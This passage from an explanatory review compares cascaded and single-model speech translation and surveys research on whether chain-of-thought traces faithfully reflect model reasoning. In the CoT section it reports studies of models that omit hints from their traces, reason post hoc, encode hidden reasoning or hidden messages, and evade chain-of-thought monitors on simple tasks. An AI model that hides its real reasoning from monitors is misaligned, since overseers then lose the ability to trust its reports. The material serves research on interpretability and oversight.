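Min and colleagues kept the cascade but gave its translator more information. They first examined the recogniser's 20 best candidates for each sentence. On average, the top candidate contained 92.0% of the words in the correct transcript, and all 20 together contained 95.5%. When they translated each of the top five separately, the top candidate gave the best translation only 45% of the time. When one speaker said "has put the race on the top", the top candidate had "rays", while lower candidates had "race", "raised" and "raise".

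Their system lines up the top five candidates word by word and translates them together. At the end of each step, it averages the network's internal results across the candidates, then chooses the next piece of the translation. In another example, the recogniser's first choice contained the non-words "golgy" and "golji", but the translator gave more weight to a lower candidate that had "Golgi apparatus". The full system also receives a sequence of codes, drawn from a set of 1,000, that a speech model called HuBERT produces from the audio. These codes can preserve details of the sound that the candidates leave out.

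The ordinary cascade scored 36.8 BLEU. Adding the candidates without lining them up gave 36.9, and the full system reached 37.3 after one pass through its training data. Min and colleagues call the final version comparable to an end-to-end model that scored 38.0. The translator scored 40.2 on correct text, so the system could still improve.

Passing five candidates makes the record longer and harder to interpret, but it still contains every word that reached the translator. A reader can see that "race" was available, though not how much weight the translator gave it, and a developer running the substitution test has to correct all five versions. The HuBERT codes weaken the guarantee more, because they come straight from the audio and people can't read them as words. Even if a developer corrects every candidate, the codes still carry information from the original sound, so the developer can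 no longer clearly attribute a remaining error to the translator. The system now has a bypass, as a CoT model does, even though its recogniser and translator remain separate.

So the word "cascade" in a product description doesn't settle whether the product is traceable. To judge that, a buyer would need to know everything that passes from one model to the next.

### How good cascades are now

Traceability would be a poor reason to choose cascades if they translated much worse than single models. Papi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, covering 16 test collections, 13 language pairs, and conditions that included stuttering, regional accents and long talks. They scored translations with a version of xCOMET that doesn't need a human translation to compare against. On standard recordings, only two of the six speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, reliably came close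 to the best cascades and sometimes beat them. For translation from English on FLEURS, a widely used set of read sentences, Voxtral scored 94.7, Qwen3-Omni 94.4 and the best cascades 93.6.

Human judges also gave the designs similar scores. Five native speakers rated 60 sentences in each of eight language pairs, and the cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and a direct model 78.3. The cascade led Voxtral by about nine points from Italian into English but trailed it by about four from English into Spanish. With so few sentences per pair, the overall averages are weak evidence that either design is better.

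These comparisons mix the effect of the design with the quality of the language models inside. A *matched-backbone cascade* reduces that problem by using, as its translator, the same language model that the speech model contains. Papi and colleagues compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades built on Qwen3:

| Test set and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Best Qwen3 cascade | Recogniser in that cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
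| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | Canary |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | Whisper |
| CoVoST 2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | Seamless |
| CoVoST 2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | Seamless |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | Canary |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | Canary |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | Whisper |

The single model wins five of the seven comparisons, but never by more than 1.4 points. Papi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that human judges would agree with a difference of 2 xCOMET points about 90% of the time. The table favours the cascade, because it uses the best recogniser for each test set, chosen after the results were known. A poor choice can lower the score considerably. On WMT, a set of YouTube recordings, the same Qwen3 translator scored 65.0 with Whisper and 35.8 with Seamless.

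The recogniser probably also explains why results differ for less widely supported languages. In *NaijaS2ST*, the best direct model and the audio language model Gemini 3.1 both beat the cascade on Nigerian languages, which the paper links to transcription errors. Single models also have an advantage in noisy recordings, where recognisers sometimes produce text that nobody spoke and the translator cannot detect the error. On hesitant and broken speech, however, *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* found that open-source cascades performed much better than the open models that take audio directly.

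A written transcript can also help a system get exact details right. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) covers systems that turn spoken commands into structured instructions. In three noisy examples, recognition errors led the cascade to the wrong result, while the speech model identified the intended meaning from the audio. In a fourth, the speech model identified the type of request but wrote "rock" where the user had said "rap". The cascade had a correct transcript and output "rap".

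Contest entrants also still choose cascades. Papi and colleagues note that cascades outperformed direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 campaigns of IWSLT, the main annual contest in speech translation. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* describes cascaded entries in every language direction. The team used cascades partly because they could choose each component freely. They also hope that a strong cascade will show which audio and text components to combine in a later speech language model.

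## The case that a written step need not be an explanation

Unlike the translator in a cascade, a single model that writes intermediate text can reach its output without using that text. Sceptics have studied this mainly in text-only language models. There, the question corresponds to the audio, the reasoning trace to the transcript, and the answer to the translation, so bypassing the written step means getting from the question to the answer without using the trace.

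Many researchers treat traces as explanations anyway. In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

Turpin and colleagues first clearly demonstrated the problem in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They placed solved examples before a question and biased them, for instance by giving the correct option the same letter every time. The models' answers shifted towards that letter, but their traces gave other reasons and never mentioned the pattern. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which disputes some of the conclusions people draw from this work, describes the experiment as a rejection of the simple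 picture in which the question produces the trace and the trace alone produces the answer.

### Three ways to fail and four tests

Turpin and colleagues used prompts designed to mislead. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions, and separated three ways in which a trace could fail:

- The model settles on its answer before it writes the trace, which is then a justification after the fact (post-hoc reasoning).
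- The trace helps only because it is long. Every extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever the token says.
- The wording carries information that a reader can't see, for example in the choice between two synonyms (encoded reasoning).

They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences. Each test changes the trace, leaves the question in place and checks the answer:

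1. *Cutting the trace short.* The model answers after seeing none of its trace, then one sentence, then two, and so on. If it already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences did not change its mind.
2. *Inserting a mistake.* Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the trace.
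3. *Paraphrasing.* Another model, which cannot see the question, rewords the start of the trace, and the original model continues. If accuracy falls, the exact wording was probably contributing something beyond its meaning.
4. *Replacing the trace with filler.* The model receives a row of dots instead of a trace. If it does better than when it answers immediately, the extra tokens help even when they are meaningless.

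In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of the whole population has at least four. It correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the written numbers clearly affected the answer.

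The table gives results for five of the eight question sets. The dependence scores summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the trace. A score of zero means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Dependence, trace cut short | Dependence, mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
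| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. On LogiQA, the trace influenced answers without making them much more accurate, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its written steps. The same caution applies to the gains in BLEU from writing a transcript.

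Paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy, and filler did not help, so in 2023 only the first kind of failure had much support. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the one with 175 billion. They suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without a trace and so relies on it less. A replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined whether the effect of size holds in other model families. Its title refers to a weakness in the measure, which is that a model that already knows the answer is unlikely to change it.

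Recent figures from the first test are hard to interpret too. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared answers with and without a trace on 100 school maths problems. The trace changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. But each trace was scored separately, and averaging over more traces should not change the expected share. The jump therefore looks more like a measurement problem than a change in how the model reasons.

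### Answers settled in advance

Newer experiments look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded each model's internal state just before the first word of the trace, and averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no". The difference between the averages,

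w = μ(yes) − μ(no),

gives a direction in the model's internal space. They then predicted answers to new questions from how closely the model's state pointed along w. Their measure of success, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was at least 0.988 for every model on questions about anachronisms and on questions about social behaviour. On logical deduction, where traces helped accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

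To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's state while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one trace, the model supported its new answer by claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it wrote true statements and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. However, the push continued throughout the trace, so it could have changed the answer partly by changing the text. The cases where the conclusion did not follow are better evidence that something besides the written argument decided the answer.

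Larger models show a similar divide between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, both trained to reason at length. At successive points in a trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: from the model's internal state, by forcing the model to answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU, the first two methods often succeeded long before the third. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the text-based predictions lagged much less. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap in how quickly the internal and text-based predictions improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

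Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the same pattern with planted mistakes. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step and made the model continue. The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The maths questions had been given different kinds of mistakes, so Jia and Mu also planted wrong numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of these made the final answer wrong.

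A low figure doesn't always mean that the model ignored the text. A model can also notice the mistake and correct it, and Jia and Mu found that fewer errors spread in a small model trained to reason. They had difficulty telling the two cases apart. The share of surviving answers labelled as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave the model that classified the results.

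### Filler that now helps

The filler result of 2023 no longer holds for the strongest models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks, and warned against assuming that larger models would fail to use it just because Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had. In late 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems that it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger gain for Gemini 3 Pro, from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts, with 300 counting tokens written out before the answer.

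Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in computer code. They used the same filler for every question, so it could not contain information about the answer. Many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. The gains depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler, and were smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from hidden work on the question, because in one multiplication test filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler positions from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, including the question.

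The evidence for encoded reasoning comes from more artificial settings. Baherwani and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to hide reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text, and others in which badly chosen rewards led models to pass hidden messages. These experiments show that encoded reasoning is possible, but they don't show that it is common in everyday traces.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

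Researchers at Anthropic applied Turpin's method to reasoning models in 2025. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents unfaithful traces even on ordinary prompts with no planted hints.

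These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first method searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had a panel of three language models judge the traces in which it found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of traces each method counted as faithful.

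| Traces | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hint from a person the model might want to please | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models under the panel and seventh under Sonnet. For sycophancy hints, the panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only two that the panel rejected. The two methods seem to apply different standards for what counts as acknowledging a hint. A trace can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as independently derived. Rates from papers that used different judges therefore can't be safely compared, and the 39% for DeepSeek-R1 may reflect the scoring as much as the model.

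In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test, arguing that a trace that omits a hint may be an incomplete summary of the model's reasoning rather than a false one. When they drew 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one small Gemma model but stayed below half for two Llama models. Someone who has only one trace to read is less likely to see the professor mentioned.

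Their stronger evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the ordinary trace, cₕ the trace written after the hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The test for the direct effect adds the hint and keeps the old trace. The test for the indirect effect leaves out the hint but inserts the trace it produced. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the traces used mentioned the hint. So a hint can influence the answer through a trace that doesn't mention it. Turpin's result shows that traces omit causes, which is different from having no effect on the answer.

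### When the model needs the written steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the main reply to the sceptics in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, or because it cannot do the task otherwise. In the second case, its working has to appear somewhere in the text.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave the model a clue to each. Since the model could not solve the problems unaided, a correct answer meant that it had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others required steps such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002.

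In 21,272 runs with clues that models could not use without written steps, METR found only three traces that plausibly hid what the model had done. Its standard was looser than the one in the hint tests, because it accepted a trace that either acknowledged the clue or showed all the main steps. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that claims to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7 still passes, because the calculation is visible. Another model, given the problem and the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. So even an unfaithful trace can be informative. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and worried that this prompt also made them mention the clues more.

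In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models from six families. All of them followed simple hints without saying so more often than chance would explain, GPT-5.5 by 38 percentage points. With hints that required calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. Some models may have declined to follow the harder hints, and the experiment could not distinguish this from being unable to hide their use of them. Dhoot and Hao also found that most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Any argument for trusting written steps because the model needs them therefore has to be checked again for each new model.

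### From arguments to transcripts

The argument that a model must rely on a written step it needs is less reassuring for transcripts than for hard reasoning, because many speech models can translate without a transcript. A recognised transcript added little to average BLEU in Hu and colleagues' tests, but more to the scores for Russian, Swedish and Slovenian in Gállego and colleagues' tests. If the pattern from text-only models holds, the transcript should influence the translation more for those three languages. But this is a prediction, and average scores can't show which individual sentences needed a transcript.

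Three of Lanham's tests also work well on transcripts. If a tester plants a mistake such as "sheep", the recording provides a definite alternative, whereas in a free-form argument it is often unclear what the model would otherwise have concluded. Cutting a transcript short may reveal more than cutting an argument short. If the transcript stops at "They sold the" and the German translation still ends with the right noun, the noun came from the audio or from a guess. Replacing the transcript with filler can show whether the model benefits from extra tokens that contain no words from the recording. Researchers have also run such tests on models that write free-form reasoning about audio.

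Paraphrasing works badly as a test of transcripts. Rewording an argument can leave its conclusion intact, but changing "sold the ship" to "found a buyer for the vessel" gives the translator a different sentence to translate. The test is also less necessary for transcripts, because the recording largely fixes the words. If a model hid information in its choice of words, it would make recognition errors, which anyone with a correct transcript could count. To avoid these errors, it would have to hide the information in punctuation, capitals or spelling, which an experimenter could standardise before running the translation again.

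The hint tests have no close counterpart for transcripts, since a transcript gives no reasons and scoring its accuracy doesn't require a judge to decide whether a passing mention counts. Zaman and Srivastava's two effects do apply. The direct effect corresponds to the bypass, and the indirect effect to the influence of the written words.

Results from Cox and colleagues complicate the advice to edit the transcript and run the model again. When they deleted the trace, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading trace on the anachronism questions, more than half of every model's answers changed. The models could mostly reach the same answers without the trace, but a misleading one could still change them. A speech model might likewise change "Schaf" to "Schiff" when a user corrects "sheep" to "ship" in the transcript, even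 if it would have produced "Schaf" from the recording alone. To find that out, the user would have to run the model a third time with the transcript removed.

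## Does the translation follow the transcript or the audio?

Before large language models took audio as input, speech translation models could already write both a transcript and a translation, and the two texts sometimes disagreed. Researchers at Apple studied the problem in 2020 because translation apps often display both. In a conversation between people with no common language, the speaker checks the transcript and the listener reads the translation. If the texts contain different mistakes, the two people will struggle to work out what went wrong.

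In *Consistent Transcription and Translation of Speech*, Sperber, Setiawan and colleagues (2020) call a transcript and its translation consistent if they mean the same thing, preferably in a similar style. In one of their inconsistent examples, the transcript correctly has "replay", but the German translation has "ersetzen", which means "replace". A consistent pair can still be inaccurate. The transcript "They sold the sheep" and the translation "Sie haben das Schaf verkauft" are fully consistent even if the speaker said "ship".

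### How well the two texts agreed

The Apple team devised four automatic measures:

- *Lexical consistency* uses a table of word translations to estimate how well each word in one text matches some word in the other.
- *Surface consistency* measures how many stretches of at least five characters the texts share, which helps to catch names spelled in two ways.
- *Error correlation* checks whether sentences with poor transcripts also tend to have poor translations.
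- A *combined score* for dialogue multiplies the accuracy of the transcript by that of the translation, because a conversation needs both.

The paper also reports 63,412 ratings from 58 people who knew English and German. Raters saw a transcript and a translation without the recording, and scored how well their meanings matched, from 1 (completely different meaning) to 4 (little or no mismatch). The texts came from seven designs and from human translators, and covered 2,641 passages of TED talks.

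| Design | Input to the translation step | Consistency rating | Word error rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate models | Audio | 2.20 | 21.6% | 11.0 |
| Direct model, shared encoder | Audio | 2.72 | 23.6% | 18.4 |
| Direct model, all weights shared | Audio | 2.78 | 23.6% | 19.0 |
| Single sequence, transcript first | Audio and transcript | 2.88 | 21.9% | 19.2 |
| Cascade | Transcript | 3.12 | 21.6% | 19.2 |
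| Two-stage model | Recogniser's internal states | 3.17 | 22.2% | 20.1 |
| Triangle model | Recogniser's internal states and audio | 3.19 | 22.2% | 19.9 |
| Human texts | – | 3.59 | – | – |

The transcript and translation were least consistent in direct models, where the translation step had no access to the transcript. One such model transcribed "is based on advances in energy" as "based on it, it dances in in energy", but its German translation meant "based on energy", which was closer to the speaker's words.

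Raters found the single-sequence model, the closest predecessor of today's CoT speech models, less consistent than the cascade. That result may not apply to current models, because the earlier model's decoder was an older kind of network that had to carry the whole transcript forward in a running state, whereas a current language model can draw on each written word directly.

Agreement also doesn't prove that a translation came from its transcript. Sperber and colleagues took the triangle model's best candidates for each sentence and selected the pair with the highest lexical consistency. Both reported consistency measures improved, while BLEU fell from 19.9 to 19.5. The selection happened after the model had written its candidates, so it made the texts match better without making either depend more on the other. Sperber and colleagues also observe that when a translation error is unavoidable,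 putting the same error in the transcript would improve consistency. For example, a system that correctly recognised "ship" but translated it as "Schaf" (German for "sheep") could raise its consistency score by writing "sheep" in the transcript.

*Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* infers strong consistency between transcript and translation from average scores. With the recogniser's weights fixed during joint training, the word error rate was 10.6% instead of 13.0%, and BLEU was 28.4 instead of 28.1. The team left measuring consistency directly for later. Their translator receives the recogniser's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, squared and rescaled to make the most likely word stand out. If the recogniser gives "sheep" 0.55 and "ship" 0.45, the translator receives about 0.60 and 0.40, but the displayed transcript contains only "sheep".

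### One model, run with and without its audio

To find out what a translation depends on, an experimenter has to change the input to the translation step. Romero-Díaz and colleagues did this with SalamandraTA, a text translation model with 7 billion parameters that covers 35 European languages. To let it take in speech, they first used a speech encoder called mHuBERT to turn each second of sound into 25 vectors, then replaced each vector with the nearest of 500 codes, called speech units. They added these units to the model's vocabulary, so a ten-second recording became a sequence of 250 units.

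They trained the model on more than 10,000 hours of English speech with transcripts, about 500 hours of speech with translations, and up to 50,000 pairs of translated sentences for each language. The translations were into Catalan, German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. The sentence pairs came from the transcripts and translations of the same 500 hours, so the CoT run and the self-cascade were trained on the same translations, unlike the two runs that Huang and colleagues compared.

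The team trained three versions of the model:

- The *base* version saw speech translation only in CoT format, with a transcript before each translation.
- The *dual* version saw CoT format in 25% of its speech translation examples, and in the other 75% translated directly from speech.
- The *noisy* version saw CoT examples in which some transcripts contained a wrong passage. The team altered 25% of the samples and did not train the model to reproduce the altered transcripts, since that would have damaged its speech recognition.

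### Measuring the share of the speech units

The first test looked inside the network with Value Zeroing, a method that Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, developed for text models. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that state in every layer. To update token i, the layer adds up contributions from the tokens it can draw on:

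zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the "value" of token j, the content it contributes, and αᵢⱼ is the weight of that content in the calculation for token i. Value Zeroing sets one vⱼ to zero, keeps all the weights unchanged and computes the rest of the layer. The distance between the new and original states of token i measures how much token i depended on token j in that layer. Deleting token j would be a cruder test, because it would also change the weights for all the other tokens.

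Romero-Díaz and colleagues scaled the distances so that all contributions to an output token summed to 1. They added up the contributions separately for the speech units, the transcript and the translation so far, then averaged each total over the output tokens and layers. The speech units contributed 0.023 in the base version, 0.035 in the dual version and 0.051 in the noisy version. Almost all the rest came from the transcript and the translation already written.

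Training therefore changed the share considerably, but even the noisy version drew about 95% of its measured input from other tokens. It is less clear how far to trust the absolute figures. Mohebbi and colleagues compared several such methods with the drop in a model's confidence when they blanked out a word. Value Zeroing agreed best with this drop, but the correlation was only 0.26 for an ordinary model and 0.31 for a fine-tuned one. (Raw attention weights, the αᵢⱼ above, had correlations slightly below zero.) Those tests used text models that fill in missing words, not models that write translations of speech. The differences between versions of one model, which are threefold or smaller, are probably safer to interpret than the 2.3% figure itself.

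### "The sun shines about 70 km thick"

The second test put wrong words into the transcript and left the recording unchanged. For example, a sentence that began "The crust is about 70 km thick" was changed to begin "The sun shines about 70 km thick". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the false passages, which matched the original in length and fitted the grammar but were unrelated to what the speaker said. They covered 2.5% to 30% of the words. The team then compared the translations' xCOMET scores with those for correct transcripts.

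The base version's CoT translation scores fell at almost the same rate as those of the self-cascade, which had only the false text. If the base version had used the recording to check its transcript, its scores should have fallen more slowly. The dual version declined slightly more slowly. The noisy version lost very little, even when 30% of the words were wrong.

This is much stronger evidence than the internal shares because it concerns the model's output. Although the base version had access to a recording that clearly contradicted the transcript, it mostly translated the transcript. It behaved like a cascade, despite having the audio that is supposed to set CoT apart from one.

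### Two readings of the same words

The third test used pairs of recordings that have the same correct transcript but different meanings. *Speech is More Than Words* (Tsiamas, Sperber et al., 2024) introduced the test set, ContraProST, which is built from English sentences whose meaning depends on prosody. For example, "John laughed at the party" with a pause after "laughed" means that John laughed while at a party, which in German is "John lachte während der Party". With the pause after "at", it means that he was making fun of the party, and the German needs "über die Party". GPT-4 wrote the sentences and translated both readings, and a speech synthesiser produced the recordings. The pairs cover stress, pauses, question intonation, emotion and politeness.

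Let Xᵃ and Xᵇ be the two recordings, Yᵃ and Yᵇ their reference translations, and f(Y | X) the xCOMET similarity between the reference Y and what the model writes for the recording X. A model solves a pair under the strict "Global" rule only if both of these hold:

f(Yᵃ | Xᵃ) > f(Yᵇ | Xᵃ) and f(Yᵇ | Xᵇ) > f(Yᵃ | Xᵇ)

A model that writes the same translation for both recordings can't pass. The same reference will be closer to that translation both times, so one of the inequalities must fail. A looser "Directional" rule adds the two differences and requires only a positive total.

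Tsiamas and colleagues ran one model, SeamlessM4T, both directly and as a cascade. Under the Global rule, it solved an average of 13.1% of pairs directly and 8.9% as a cascade across German, Spanish and Japanese. Cascades can solve some pairs because a recogniser may write a question mark or produce slightly different words for the two recordings. A cascade whose recogniser wrote no punctuation solved 2.5%.

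Romero-Díaz and colleagues applied the Global rule to German and Spanish but gave half a point for tied comparisons, so their figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. The table also includes their average xCOMET scores on FLEURS for ordinary translation into all six languages.

| Version | Speech share | Prosody, CoT | Prosody, self-cascade | xCOMET, CoT | xCOMET, self-cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
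| Base | 0.023 | 16.62 | 15.33 | 86.72 | 87.03 |
| Dual | 0.035 | 16.67 | 15.37 | 89.02 | 89.01 |
| Noisy | 0.051 | 17.65 | 15.42 | 87.84 | 87.47 |

The self-cascade's score of about 15 must come from ties, differences between transcripts and some randomness in how the model picks words. CoT's advantage over the self-cascade suggests use of the audio. This advantage was 1.3 points in the base and dual versions and 2.2 in the noisy one. The noisy version's training did not teach it about intonation, so the larger gap suggests that it learned to use the recording more generally, and not only to detect false passages. But all the gaps are small. Reducing speech to 500 codes may also have removed some of the intonation before the language model received it, which would limit every version.

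Access to the audio made almost no difference on ordinary translation. The dual version translated best, about two points above the base version, but it did equally well with the audio removed, so its higher quality is not evidence that it used the audio.

### Sound in the states of written words

Information from the audio can also reach the translation through the transcript's positions in the network, so a low share for the speech units doesn't show that the translation made little use of the audio.

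After the model writes "sheep", it processes that word with the speech units still in its input. In each layer, the hidden state at the position of "sheep" can draw on the units for the spoken word. By the later layers, that state may contain information that the written word does not, for instance that the vowel was short and the word was probably "ship". The model can then use this state when it writes the German noun. Value Zeroing counts the state's whole contribution as the transcript's because it came from the transcript's position. Mohebbi and colleagues themselves point out that a token's state already contains context from earlier layers.

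Information from the audio could therefore bypass the transcript's text in two ways. The translation could draw on the speech units directly, or it could draw on information about the sound carried in the model's internal states for the transcript's words. The reported share measures only the first.

The self-cascade blocks both routes because it recomputes the states of the written words from the same transcript, with no audio in the input. If sound carried in the CoT run's word states had been correcting false words in the base version, that run would have lost less translation quality than the self-cascade as the corruption increased. It did not, so a large hidden correction is unlikely in that version.

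The comparison does not rule out that the audio had some effect. Averages can hide sentences where the audio helped and others where it hurt. Audio that only confirmed a correct word would not change the scores either. The false passages were also all fluent text unrelated to the recording, so the test provides little evidence about words that sound alike.

An experimenter could separate the routes by blocking them one at a time. The first run would stop the translation from drawing on the speech units but keep the transcript's states as the model had computed them. The second would recompute those states without audio and let the translation draw on the speech units. If the noun came out as "Schiff" only in the first run, information from the audio must have reached the translation through the transcript's states.

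### Other models favour text too

Romero-Díaz and colleagues studied one model with English speech, but models from other companies also sometimes follow the text instead of the audio. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired recordings in eight languages with transcripts that differed in one detail, such as "five cats" where the speaker said "three cats". Billa warned the models in the prompt that the transcript might be incorrect and asked them to answer from the audio. The share of valid answers that followed the text was 16.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 23.2% for GPT-4o, 48.8% for Ultravox and 63.2% for Qwen2-Audio.

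These models generally understood the recordings. Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from audio alone. The models had difficulty when one source was audio and the other was text. When Billa replaced the recording with its automatic transcript, so that both sources were text, Gemini followed the wrong one in only 1.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 0.9%.

*When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025) reports that Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy on questions about recordings fell from 87.8% to 1.7% when contradictory text accompanied the audio. However, the prompt introduced the text as a description derived from the audio, which gave the model a reason to rely on it.

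Two of Billa's further experiments are relevant to CoT. In one, requiring Gemini to transcribe the speech before answering raised the share of answers that followed the false text from 19% to 33% on the English and Japanese questions. Billa suggests that transcribing made the model rely more on text in general, but the false transcript may also have influenced the one Gemini wrote. In the other, telling Gemini that the supplied transcript was deliberately corrupted cut the share to 3.8%.

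The other experiment trained Ultravox on conflicting examples. Training only the adapter that connects the audio encoder to the language model made Ultravox follow the text more often, while training the language model made it do so less often. This fits the SalamandraTA results, where the encoder stayed fixed and training on noisy transcripts could change only the language model. The audio was available throughout, and training changed how much weight it received when it conflicted with the text.

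### How noisy training protects the translation

The noisy version still drew mainly on its transcript, yet false words in the transcript hardly hurt it. Romero-Díaz and colleagues conclude that it can use the speech to recover from errors. They don't establish how, but a small average share is compatible with heavy use of the audio in a few places. If the speech units had a share of 0.35 for two words of a 20-word translation and 0.02 for the other eighteen, the average would be 0.053, close to the reported figure. The model might translate from the transcript where it matches the recording and draw on the speech units where it doesn't. This can't be confirmed from the paper, which gives one average share for each version and no separate figure for false passages.

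The model's internal states for the written words may also contain information from the audio. Noisy training rewards a model for detecting that "sun shines" does not match the speech units. The model could do this while processing the transcript, before the translation begins, and Value Zeroing would still attribute the contribution to the transcript. The model may recognise the spoken words internally as well, without writing them.

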